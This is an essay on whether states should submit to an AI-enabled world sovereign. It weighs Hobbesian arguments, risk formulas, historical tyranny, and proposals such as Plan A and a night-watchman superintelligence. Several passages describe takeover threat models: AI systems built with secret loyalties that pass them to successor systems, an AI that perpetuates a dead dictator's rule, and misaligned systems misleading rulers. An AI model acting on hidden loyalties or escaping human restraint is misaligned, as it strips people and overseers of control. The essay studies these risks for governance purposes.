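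One objection is that Rost's conclusion is built into the test. The six dimensions come largely from democratic theory, so an AI that nobody understands was bound to do badly. Rost replies that the same test gives mixed results for human institutions, and that it separates problems that better design might solve from those that need new ideas. This is a reasonable defense of the test's usefulness, but a test can distinguish well among human institutions and still rule out any superhuman one from the start.

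People can also evaluate some things they couldn't have produced themselves. Amateurs can tell that a chess program plays better than they do because it wins, and a mathematical proof can be much easier to check than to find. Rost allows for something like this in discussing the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People could judge such an authority by its record without following its reasoning. But government is harder to evaluate than chess. A superintelligence would change so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it, and it could influence the statistics people used to judge it.

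Most of Rost's test would not trouble Hobbes, since he denies that subjects have any right to question the sovereign or hold it to account. But he too assumes that the minds involved are comparable, since he thinks people are naturally equal in practical wisdom as well as in the ability to kill. And because he holds that the duty to obey ends when protection does, subjects still have to judge whether the sovereign can protect them.

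Subjects of an ordinary king can usually judge whether he still protects them by looking for invaders or robbers. An AI ruler could control the news, the crime figures and the cameras. The most serious threat might also be a gradual change in the ruler's own goals. People could believe they were safe, and still owed it obedience, long after it had stopped protecting them.

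## Weighing tyranny against catastrophe

Hobbes admitted that an unchecked ruler might do terrible things, but he thought people should accept that risk because the alternative was much worse. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, he writes that people may "fancy many evil consequences" of such unlimited power, but that the lack of it means perpetual war. Jones and Tian, in *Hobbes's Lesser Evil Argument for Political Authority*, point out how frank he was about the harm rulers do. He wrote that states often put innocent people to death, and he named the emperors Nero and Caligula, who did so for petty reasons.

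### A rule for avoiding disaster

Someone who follows what Kavka called disaster avoidance picks the option with the lowest chance of disaster, even if another option looks better on average. Someone who maximizes expected value instead picks the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability.

Suppose that without a ruler, Ruth has a 10% chance of dying violently and otherwise a life worth 100 to her. Under a ruler, her chance of a violent death falls to 2%, but taxes and censorship reduce the value of her life to 80. If death counts as 0, life without a ruler has an expected value of 90 and life under one has 78.4. She should therefore stay free if she wants to maximize expected value, but choose the ruler if she only wants to minimize her chance of a violent death. Expected value also favors the ruler if she values a violent death below −145. Broome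 (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, makes a similar point about climate change, arguing that people must make a moral judgment about how bad a disaster would be to know how much a small chance of it should matter.

Disaster avoidance seems not to require that judgment, which is useful when people know very little. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, notes that the rational response to a catastrophic risk may depend on whether people know the probabilities, know only which outcome is more likely, or know neither. Kavka meant his disaster-avoidance rule for choices between disasters of roughly similar gravity, where people can rank the probabilities but can't put reliable numbers on them.

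The rule would be absurd if people applied it everywhere, because Ruth would have to give up nearly everything she values to reduce her risk from 2% to 1.99%. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* also extends Martin Peterson's earlier results, which show that such rules conflict with other plausible principles of choice.

Kavka used the rule to defend nuclear deterrence. He thought a superpower would run a large risk of domination by its rival if it gave up its nuclear weapons, and a smaller risk of a worse disaster, nuclear war, if it kept them. He concluded that keeping them was permissible. Since he counted domination by a foreign power as a disaster, domination by a world sovereign should probably count as one too.

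### When tyranny is also a disaster

Once the comparison includes tyranny, caution no longer clearly favors the sovereign. The strictest form of caution, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It doesn't decide between rivalry and a sovereign, because humanity could die out under either. Bostrom remarks in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that since nobody can rule out extinction entirely, maximin implies that we should all live as if there were no tomorrow.

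Bostrom prefers a rule of thumb he calls *maxipok*, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome," meaning one without an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defines existential catastrophe to include extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, and he lists a repressive world regime as an example. He also imagines a fundamentalist movement that takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolts. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but he classifies it as endurable because humanity could recover.

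The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, draws a similar line. He counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe only if it destroys almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, though it doesn't have to last for millions of years. If those chances remain when it ends, he calls it a dark age.

Whether maxipok favors a sovereign therefore depends on whether its tyranny would last, which people can't know when they submit to it. Maxipok also treats all existential catastrophes alike, although some are worse than others. Bostrom acknowledges that an existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain.

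### A break-even point

A simple formula shows how much depends on the badness of tyranny. Count a catastrophe as a loss of 1, tyranny as a loss of *k*, and anything else as no loss. The other letters are probabilities:

- *a* is the chance of catastrophe if rivalry continues.
- *w* is the chance that the transition to a sovereign causes a catastrophe.
- *r* is the chance of a later catastrophe under the sovereign, if the transition goes well.
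- *t* is the chance that the sovereign becomes a tyrant, if there is no catastrophe.

The expected loss from rivalry is *a*. A sovereign brings an expected loss of *w* from the transition. With probability 1 − *w* the world gets through it, and then faces an expected loss of *r* from later catastrophes and (1 − *r*)*tk* from tyranny. States should submit only if

*a* > *w* + (1 − *w*)[*r* + (1 − *r*)*tk*].

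Suppose *a* is 0.20, *w* is 0.05, *r* is 0.02 and *t* is 0.30. The right-hand side is then about 0.069 + 0.279*k*, which is less than 0.20 if *k* is below about 0.47. With these invented numbers, states should submit if tyranny is less than about half as bad as a catastrophe.

With the same numbers, disaster avoidance gives no clear answer because the result depends on what counts as a disaster. If only catastrophes count, the chance of disaster is 20% under rivalry and about 7% with a sovereign. If tyranny counts too, the chance with a sovereign rises to about 35%, and rivalry is safer.

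The break-even value of *k* also changes a great deal with the other numbers:

| Change to the example | States should submit if *k* is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.47 |
| Transition risk of 15% instead of 5% | 0.13 |
| Chance of tyranny of 60% instead of 30% | 0.23 |
| Chance of tyranny of 10% instead of 30% | 1.41 |
| Catastrophe risk under rivalry of 40% instead of 20% | 1.19 |
| A 15% chance of tyranny under rivalry too, if there is no catastrophe | 0.82 |

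The last row corrects a bias in the formula, which assumes that rivalry never leads to tyranny. The winner of an AI race could turn out to be a tyrant, even if no one had agreed to submit.

Merely matching the expected loss under rivalry may also be too low a standard for a sovereign. Jones and Tian explain that lesser-evil arguments usually require the harm someone causes to be much smaller than the harm they prevent. If *k* is 0.4, the expected loss is about 18% with a sovereign and 20% under rivalry. That is a small difference to justify imposing a ruler on everyone, especially when all the numbers are guesses.

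The estimate of *k* depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), notes that about a quarter of Cambodia's people died in roughly three years of Khmer Rouge rule. If the same share of the world's population died under a global ruler, the toll would exceed Bostrom's 15% threshold for the devastation of civilization. If catastrophe means devastation at that threshold, *k* could be above 1 even if the regime soon fell. If it means extinction, *k* would be much lower for a short tyranny, though Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

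A tyranny might also last a generation or forever, so *k* should be an average over both possibilities. Suppose one tyranny in ten is permanent and as bad as a catastrophe, and the other nine are each a tenth as bad. Then *k* is 0.19, and states in the original example should submit. If half of tyrannies are permanent, *k* is 0.55, and those states should not submit.

### How the risks grow with time

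A small yearly risk becomes large if it continues. A 1% yearly risk of a catastrophe such as nuclear war adds up to about 63% over a century. Jebari and Adler do a similar calculation with Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, it would reach 84% over 1,000 years.

People face the danger of the transition to a sovereign only once, which favors having one. But the danger of tyranny can accumulate too, since a ruler who is kind for fifty years may have a cruel successor. For example, the transition might carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, and each year afterward a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and a 0.5% risk that the sovereign permanently becomes a tyrant.

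| Years | Catastrophe under rivalry | Catastrophe with a sovereign | Tyranny with a sovereign | Submit if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.3% | never |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 4.6% | 0.79 |
| 50 | 39% | 9.6% | 20% | 1.49 |
| 100 | 63% | 14% | 34% | 1.46 |

Over five years, a sovereign is not worth establishing even if tyranny does no harm, because the transition is as dangerous as the rivalry it ends. Over a century, the sovereign is the better choice even if tyranny is as bad as a catastrophe, provided that tyranny is unlikely in any one year. If the yearly risk of tyranny is 2% instead of 0.5%, the break-even *k* over a century falls to 0.66, so the sovereign is better only if tyranny is less than 0.66 times as bad as a catastrophe.

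States can also put off submitting to a sovereign. They could still submit after ten more years of rivalry, but they may never be able to undo submission to an unchecked sovereign. Bostrom argues that because people may be deeply confused about what the best future would be, they should preserve their ability to find out and change course. However, if rivalry carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, a ten-year delay carries a risk of almost 10%. Waiting is worth that risk only if states are likely to learn something important, such as how to tell whether an AI ruler is trustworthy.

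### The death tolls of governments and of anarchy

History gives some idea of how dangerous governments can be. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times as many as died in battle. He called such killing *democide*. He later raised his figure for the whole century to 262 million, partly because he decided to count China's famine during the Great Leap Forward as democide.

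Caplan attributes about 20 million civilian deaths to the Soviet Union, 25 million to Nazi Germany and 65 million to Maoist China, including 30 million from the famine. *Stable totalitarianism*, an essay on such regimes, estimates that their worst crimes killed tens of millions of people, perhaps over 100 million, roughly as many as both world wars together.

All these figures are open to dispute. Rummel attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union, three times as many as Caplan did. Critics say Rummel relied on published estimates without checking their quality, and the historian Tomislav Dulić argued that his figures for communist Yugoslavia were much too high. Caplan took his Soviet figure from *The Black Book of Communism*, and two of its main contributors accused its editor of being determined to reach a total of 100 million deaths for all communist regimes. Historians also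 disagree about when to count a famine caused by a government as killing.

Hobbes would ask how many people die without a government. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), collected data on stateless societies in which war killed an average of about 524 of every 100,000 people each year. He estimated about 60 per 100,000 for the world in the twentieth century, including deaths from genocide and man-made famine under rulers such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao. If he is right, people in stateless societies were nearly nine times as likely to die from organized violence.

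Pinker's critics doubt both sides of this comparison. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argued that Pinker's archaeological examples were unusually violent. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg studied killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers and found that most came from personal disputes and only a minority resembled war. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argue that death tolls from war vary so much that several peaceful decades are poor evidence of a decline. An average from the past may therefore greatly understate how many people a single future war could kill.

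Karl Widerquist and Grant McCall use anthropological evidence against what they call the Hobbesian hypothesis, that everyone under a government is at least as well off as they could expect to be without one. Jones and Tian reply that Hobbes claimed only that people in general are safer, and that he knew a ruler might kill some of them. This claim is easier to defend, but it is still about how often people die violently, so evidence could show it is wrong.

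Even if Pinker is right, his figures are of little use in judging a world sovereign. They show what people may gain by moving from a stateless society to a state, and most people already have that gain. A world government could add only protection from wars between states and from shared dangers such as an escaped AI.

Rummel's figures don't transfer well to a world government either. Most of Nazi Germany's victims were in countries it had occupied, and a world government would have no foreign countries to occupy, though it could treat a rebellious region the same way. But every tyrant in his data had foreign rivals and depended on human subjects, and a world ruler with advanced AI might be restrained by neither.

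### Caplan on tyranny without rivals

Caplan argues that foreign rivals are the main reason the worst regimes of the twentieth century didn't last. Nazi Germany fell only because other countries defeated it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was secure even while millions starved. Their successors relaxed the system when conditions were comparatively good, so its failure wasn't the reason it ended. Caplan thinks the new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it.

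Caplan thinks they lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian state can try to prevent this by isolating itself, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But isolation also cuts it off from foreign ideas, so it falls behind, and its rivals may eventually be able to overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would avoid this dilemma, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

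Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He lowers his estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if that number falls to one. He admits these are guesses, but they show how much he thinks the risk depends on whether rival states exist.

If *t* is 25% in the original example and a thousand years of totalitarianism is as bad as a catastrophe, states should submit only if rivalry carries more than about a 30% risk of catastrophe. Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action. He worries that people exaggerate dangers and then create a world government that is worse than the dangers themselves. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over such risks.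 The only risk in the book that gave him pause was nuclear war, which is one of the main risks of continued rivalry.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin guesses on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%, which is compatible with Caplan's 25%. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, thinks Caplan's 5% is much too high because most long-lasting tyrannies would not be truly perpetual. But Caplan's estimate is for regimes that last 1,000 years, not perpetual ones, so the two are partly estimating different things.

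80,000 Hours also points out that a regime could make its rule permanent only if it first dominated much of the world and then eliminated outside competition, internal resistance and social change. These obstacles are good reason to doubt that a national dictator could succeed. A global sovereign would already dominate the world and have no outside competition.

Totalitarian rule can also make other catastrophes more likely. Caplan notes that people under such regimes are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. The chance of a later catastrophe, *r*, may therefore rise if the sovereign becomes a tyrant. Such regimes are better at handling dangers they take seriously, because they can direct a whole economy toward one goal, as Stalin did to get nuclear weapons. AI could help a tyrant get bad news, since a monitoring system has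 no career or family for the regime to threaten. But a misaligned system could mislead the tyrant.

### AI and permanent autocracy

Caplan expected new technology to make totalitarianism last longer mainly by solving the problem of succession. He thought the main threat to these regimes was hidden skeptics within the ruling party, such as those who might one day lead it, rather than dissidents. Better surveillance alone would therefore do little. He imagined that regimes might detect these skeptics with brain scans, screen people's genes for independence of mind, or keep the same leader alive indefinitely.

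A human dictator needs heirs and officials who share his goals, and he can't be sure that they do. He could instead leave power to an AI that kept following his instructions after his death. The AI could store copies of those instructions and check each new version of itself against them. This would require reliable alignment, so progress in making AI safe could also make it easier for a tyranny to last forever.

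Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, warned that someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties, so that they appeared to serve a government or company while really serving one person. These systems might then pass that loyalty on to the AI they helped build. A world government that began with elections and courts could lose control to such a person without knowing it, and replacing its human leaders would not restore control.

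Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* suggested that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might let one country or bloc subdue the rest. Caplan doubted that a world government would arise this way, because he thought modern communications made it very unlikely that the leader could keep a monopoly on the breakthrough for long enough to realign world politics. His objection is stronger if rivals need only months to catch up and the leader needs years to turn its advantage into power. An intelligence explosion could reverse this, letting the leader turn its advantage into power before rivals catch up.

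AI might also help people resist. Ord notes that the internet and encrypted messages have given rebels new tools, and he thinks the balance between rulers and rebels could stay as it is or shift toward freedom. But he sees a credible chance that it will shift toward control, because AI can monitor everything that happens in public, online and off. Allan Dafoe, in a research agenda on AI governance, writes that lie detection, social manipulation and autonomous weapons could also make totalitarianism robust.

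A permanent autocracy might not kill many people. Caplan observes that if drugs or genetic engineering made people docile, a regime could achieve its aims without extreme brutality, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Highly persuasive AI might have the same effect. Someone who measures tyranny by its death toll would give such a regime a low *k*. But Bostrom cites *Brave New World* as an example of an existential catastrophe, because a world government that no revolt could overthrow might permanently stop humanity's development.

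## Whether the sovereign has to be unchecked

A permanent tyranny would be less likely if courts, elections or member states could restrain the world authority. Hobbes thought they couldn't. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, he says the diseases that destroy a commonwealth include the opinions that the sovereign must obey the civil laws and that sovereign power can be divided.

### Hobbes against limits and divided powers

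If a law limits what the sovereign may do, somebody has to decide whether the sovereign has broken it. If the sovereign decides, the law is no real limit. If a court decides and can punish the sovereign, the court has become the sovereign. Limiting the court would take a third power that can punish it, and so on without end. Hobbes concludes in chapter 20 that anyone who thinks sovereign power is too great and wants to reduce it must submit to a greater power.

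Hobbes separately argues against sharing power among several bodies, because "powers divided mutually destroy each other." He describes a state where one man commands the army, an assembly controls taxes and a third body has a say in the laws, and calls it three factions rather than one commonwealth. He compares it to a man he had seen with another man growing out of his side, who had his own head, arms, chest and stomach. In chapter 18, he blames the English civil war on the belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared power.

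Hobbes also thought the sovereign's main powers were useless if separated. A ruler who gives up the army can't enforce the judgments of his courts, and a ruler who gives up taxes can't pay the army. A world council that could declare an AI project dangerous but had no control over data centers would have the same problem.

### The reply from constitutional states

Many states have lasted for generations without an unchecked sovereign. Kavka, in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), and Hampton answered Hobbes by pointing out that officials in such states check one another under shared rules, and no single body has final authority over everything.

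For example, the people of Ruth and Owen's valley might avoid Hobbes's endless chain of judges by setting up a council, a court and a militia that check one another. The council makes the laws and votes on the militia's pay. The court decides whether the council has kept to the valley's charter, and the militia carries out the court's rulings. If the council defies the court, the militia stops enforcing the council's laws, and if the militia starts giving orders, the council stops paying it.

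Hobbes would object that the court and the council could disagree about the charter, with half the militia siding with each. This is a real danger. The United States had no agreed judge of whether a state could leave the Union, and in 1861 its conflict over slavery became a civil war. But undivided power doesn't prevent civil war either. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850–1864 killed perhaps 20 million people in China, where the emperor shared power with no parliament or independent court.

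The circle can also hold in a severe political crisis. In July 1974, the US Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over tape recordings that incriminated him. Nixon commanded the armed forces and the court had no soldiers, but he obeyed, and he resigned about two weeks later.

Hampton thought that people keep a constitution's rules in force by accepting them, and that elections let them withdraw support from their rulers without a revolt. Hobbes comes close to this view in *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, where he writes that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people." Hampton also argued that Hobbes's sovereign was never truly absolute, because subjects keep the right to defend themselves and must judge when to use it.

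### Whether the checks need a balance of power

Nixon needed the cooperation of people who would probably have sided with the court. A weak body can check a much stronger one this way, but only while the stronger one can't act alone. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, traces the idea to the Greek historian Polybius. He thought the Roman Republic was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each oppose an attempt to seize power, not just because Romans were virtuous.

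Suppose three equally strong villages guard the valley, so that any two can stop the third. If one village acquires machines that triple its strength, it becomes stronger than the other two combined, and they can no longer force it to obey the charter. AI could undermine a national constitution in the same way by giving a president an army that never sides with a court, or a treaty by giving one state a decisive lead over the rest.

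*AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two ways a free society could lose its balance. AGI could create a "despotic Leviathan" by making surveillance and control much easier for the state, or an "absent Leviathan" by giving private groups so much power that the state could no longer govern them. A world authority would have to avoid both, with enough power to stop a small group from releasing a pathogen but not so much that nobody could remove it.

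The constitutional reply therefore depends on a balance in which rulers need other people, even if weapons are unequal. One way to preserve this balance is to stop any state or company from getting far ahead. Another is to build the check into the AI systems themselves. Five governments could train a military AI to refuse any order that fewer than three of them had approved, so a general who seized its headquarters still couldn't command it. But someone has to maintain and retrain the AI, and if one government could do this alone, Hobbes would call that government the sovereign.

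People have proposed many authorities that are weaker than Hobbes's sovereign. They differ in what they control and who enforces their rules:

| Arrangement | What it controls | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes's league | Whatever its members promise one another | Each member for itself |
| Kant's federation | War among its members | Nobody above the members |
| Atomic control plans of 1946 | Uranium mines and the plants that could supply bombs | An international agency, backed by its members |
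| Negarchy | Violence by any of its members | The members, by restraining one another |
| A coalition AGI project | The first AGI | A board on which several governments vote |
| A one-month convention | A pause, followed by treaties | Mainly the United States |
| A US–Chinese deal on chips | The computing power used for AI | Each country, by threatening the other's data centers |
| A night-watchman superintelligence | Large wars, mass killings and rival superintelligences | The superintelligence |

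### Leagues and federations

Hobbes discusses leagues in chapter 22 of *Leviathan*. He distinguishes groups that have one person or assembly to represent all their members from groups that don't, and says that only commonwealths are "absolute" and independent. A league of commonwealths has nobody who can compel its members to keep their word, so Hobbes says it is valid only until there is a just cause of distrust.

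A league is therefore a poor way to stop an AI race, which is driven by distrust, but it may be enough for joint research on AI safety. Every government wants its own AI to obey it, so a member has little reason to ignore the findings. Rendall and colleagues argue that such research might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail, and that the first state to deploy superintelligence would then be more likely to know how to align it. The main difficulty is that some safety research might also help a rival build more capable systems.

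Kant wanted a more lasting union. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his federation would preserve the freedom of each member without acquiring "any power like that of a state." Its members would be republics, which Kant thought would be cautious about going to war because the citizens who have a say in the decision also have to fight and pay for it. He also wanted every state to receive foreign visitors without hostility, though he gave visitors no right to settle without the inhabitants' agreement.

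Advanced AI weakens Kant's reason for expecting republics to be peaceful. Citizens may worry less about a war if machines fight it and a rich economy pays for it. His federation would also have to include states that aren't republics, since China is one of the leading AI powers. Without them, the members might keep the peace among themselves while racing against everyone else.

### The plans to control atomic energy

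In March 1946, a US government committee under Dean Acheson published a plan drawn up mainly by David Lilienthal, Robert Oppenheimer and three other consultants. They argued that a ban on atomic weapons would fail if it relied on inspectors to catch cheaters, because national governments would still own the mines and factories that could supply a bomb. They therefore proposed that an international agency own or manage these facilities and license states to do less dangerous work. A government found running its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the law, whatever it intended to do with the plant.

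The Acheson–Lilienthal plan also used a balance of power. The agency would spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the plants on its territory would know that others could do the same. That government would still need time to make bombs, so the seizure would give the others warning.

Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations (UN) in June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first, and it refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

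The United States would not disarm first and trust the Soviet Union to accept controls afterward, and the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. The dispute over the veto also raised Hobbes's question of who judges, since a state that can veto its own punishment remains sovereign.

Rendall and colleagues note that some people want a similar international monopoly on advanced AI research, which would face some of the same obstacles. Computer chips could take the place of uranium, since very few factories can make the best ones. But a government that seized the data centers on its territory could start training or running AI at once, while one that seized a uranium plant would first have to build bombs. AI models are also easy to copy, so retaking the data centers might not undo the damage.

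### Negarchy and superintelligence

Deudney's term *negarchy* means an order in which powers restrain one another. In a review of *Bounding Power*, Deudney's main book on the subject, Inoguchi (2008) explains that negarchy differs from anarchy, where no authority keeps order, and from hierarchy, where order comes from subordination. Some restraints are material, such as a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons. Others are political, and people have to construct them. Deudney thinks technology pushes the world toward political union as it removes the material restraints.

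His favorite example is the United States before its civil war, when the states kept their own militias and the federal army was small. This system lasted more than 70 years, and hardly any treaties between independent countries in that period kept the peace for so long. A follower of Hobbes could still say that it ended in civil war, as divided powers always do.

Inoguchi objects that Deudney doesn't explain how the world could reach such a union without too much violence or a stifling hierarchy, both of which Deudney wants to avoid. Inoguchi asks, for example, how anyone would persuade nuclear states to give up their weapons.

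Deudney and Devanshu Singh's *Bounding Superpowers* (2024) applies republican constitutionalism, the tradition of restraining power by dividing and balancing it, to the control of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote Deudney and Singh's remark that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God." If so, mutual restraint between people and a superintelligence looks hopeless, because people would have no means of restraining it.

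Negarchy is more promising as a way for states to restrain one another before anyone builds a superintelligence. Several superintelligences might also restrain each other, as in Hendrycks's proposal, if they didn't collude.

### A coalition that votes on the first AGI

Forethought asks how to make the first AGI project's rule less dangerous if the project becomes a world government by default. It recommends that governments run the project, because corporate boards aren't designed to govern political power. A company might align its AGI to the chief executive, who could become a dictator. Even if the board kept control, a few large shareholders would in effect rule the world.

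Forethought also wants several governments to share control, so that if one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it. It would admit only democracies at first. One reason is that the United States would be unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy. Another is that 64% of respondents to a survey in 24 countries approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. The survey is weak evidence about how governments would vote, and even 31% is a worrying share.

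The arrangement would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years, when AGI could help people design something better. The model is Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites under interim rules and reorganized under permanent ones in 1973. But no member of Intelsat could have used its satellites to take over the world. A government that gained control of the AGI during the interim could refuse to renegotiate.

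Each country's share of the vote would be weighted and fixed. Under one country, one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Under one person, one vote, a country could seize power by growing its population rapidly, perhaps by creating digital citizens. Fixed weights prevent this but become unfair as populations change. Suppose two countries have 60 million and 40 million people, and 60 and 40 votes. If the smaller one grows to 240 million people, with no intention of seizing power, it has 80% of the population but still only 40% of the votes. Each of its citizens then has a sixth of the voting power of a citizen of the other country.

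The project's governing board would enforce its decisions through the AGI. The board's votes therefore matter only if the AGI follows the board rather than whichever government hosts the data centers. Forethought's checks would work best if no member could run or retrain the AGI without the others.

### A convention before it is too late

In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), also from Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a procedure for writing the rules. Experts would define a threshold for the start of an intelligence explosion, using tests of AI systems, investment figures and economic data. A panel would decide when the world had crossed it. The United States would commit in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for one month at that point and hold a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused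 too and did not steal AI models.

The delegates would draft treaties on issues that existing rules don't cover, such as new weapons of mass destruction, claims to resources in space, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace the army and police. MacAskill thinks the United States would probably still make the final decisions, much as it wrote most of the UN Charter.

The timing is the best part of the proposal. The convention would meet late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously, but before one country had far more power than all the others. Weaker states would still have some influence, because they could threaten to withhold equipment or even to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but they might have none after an intelligence explosion.

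MacAskill discusses several ways the plan could fail. A one-month pause is too long if the leader is only a few weeks ahead, and useless if the intelligence explosion is over before the delegates arrive. The treaties might also have no force if the United States soon became too strong to punish. He replies that the United States might keep its word anyway, and that the treaties could require all further AI development to go through an international project. A promise alone wouldn't satisfy Hobbes, but the international project might if the delegates set it up before they went home, though a month is very little time to do that.

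A reader of the proposal points out that the experts might declare an intelligence explosion that isn't happening, or that governments might neglect gradual dangers while they wait for one. The same reader suggests that some countries might make larger concessions because they don't expect to have to honor them, which would make the treaty easier to sign but harder to keep.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the nonprofit published in July 2026. It describes "Plan A," in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains the main steps:

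1. The two countries put inspectors in the few companies and factories that design and make AI chips.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centers. The planners estimate that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centers that both countries can monitor.
4. They raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same time, and stop at the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s to work on alignment.

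The plan assumes that each country will cheat as much as it can with the missing 1.5% of chips. The planners calculate that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Plan A has no world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies and the other countries check that it does, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) report of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the planners. If a country breaks the deal, its rival can destroy its data centers but would lose its own, which the planners call mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapses, they also want the countries to destroy any data centers built under it, so that a new race would start roughly where the old one stopped.

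This is close to a negarchy, and the planners go to great lengths to keep it balanced. *Introducing Plan A* notes that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years, so the two countries would also have to agree on limits to economic growth.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a joint ban. The critic argues that the purpose of an agreement is to replace such contests with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is supposed to do. But neither country is likely to give a third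 party the deciding vote.

One of the planners replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and offered to adopt a better procedure if anyone could suggest one. Hobbes would say that this describes two sovereigns in a state of nature. The planner can answer that each would at least know what the other was doing, which is most of what states need if they are in an assurance game.

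The threat to destroy data centers is also less stable than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would have to judge whether an AI project was dangerous, and they often disagree. Attacks on data centers might also hurt one side more than the other. Suppose the American and Chinese economies were the same size, and 60% of the American economy and 30% of the Chinese one depended on AI chips. If both countries lost all their chips, the American economy would shrink to 40% of its original size and the Chinese one to 70%, so China might be tempted to attack first.

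In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a country has broken the rules, but not why it should keep accepting them as its leaders and relative power change. The countries would also have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and each other's initial lists of chips. This objection applies to nearly every treaty. *Introducing Plan A* partly concedes the objection by treating the deal's collapse as the main risk of going too slowly and by citing the nuclear treaties that the United States and Russia let lapse.

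Plan A could also make tyranny easier at home, because governments would be able to monitor most uses of AI. The plan limits AI services that guarantee to keep no records of their users to the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, while the limit for services without any such protection is 100 billion. The critic points out that governments could drop the privacy rules and keep the monitoring. The planner replies that the deal would still work with much more privacy, and that surveillance would probably be worse without the deal.

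The planners estimate a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A. Kokotajlo thinks that even if they did, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

*Introducing Plan A* would have governments hand the "sovereignty layer" to AI systems around 2040, once people are very sure that the systems are aligned. The AIs would control the nuclear weapons, for example, and could refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. People would continue to decide ordinary policy. Hobbes would not think this division could last. He writes in chapter 18 that command of the armed forces, without anything else, "maketh him that hath it sovereign."

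### A night watchman that nobody can overpower

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superintelligence (ASI) with a narrow job. A night-watchman state, an idea popularized by the philosopher Robert Nozick, protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The superintelligence would do something similar for the world. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the superintelligence would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, it would destroy Russia's weapons without hurting anyone. It would also stop genocides and large biological attacks, but leave ordinary crime to national governments.

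The proposal assumes that people have learned to align AI. The major powers would agree on a list of the watchman's duties, then inspect its training to make sure that nobody had given it secret loyalties. They might have to accept ugly compromises, such as an exception that let China invade Taiwan. The watchman would be temporary, and countries could later form a world government if they all chose to.

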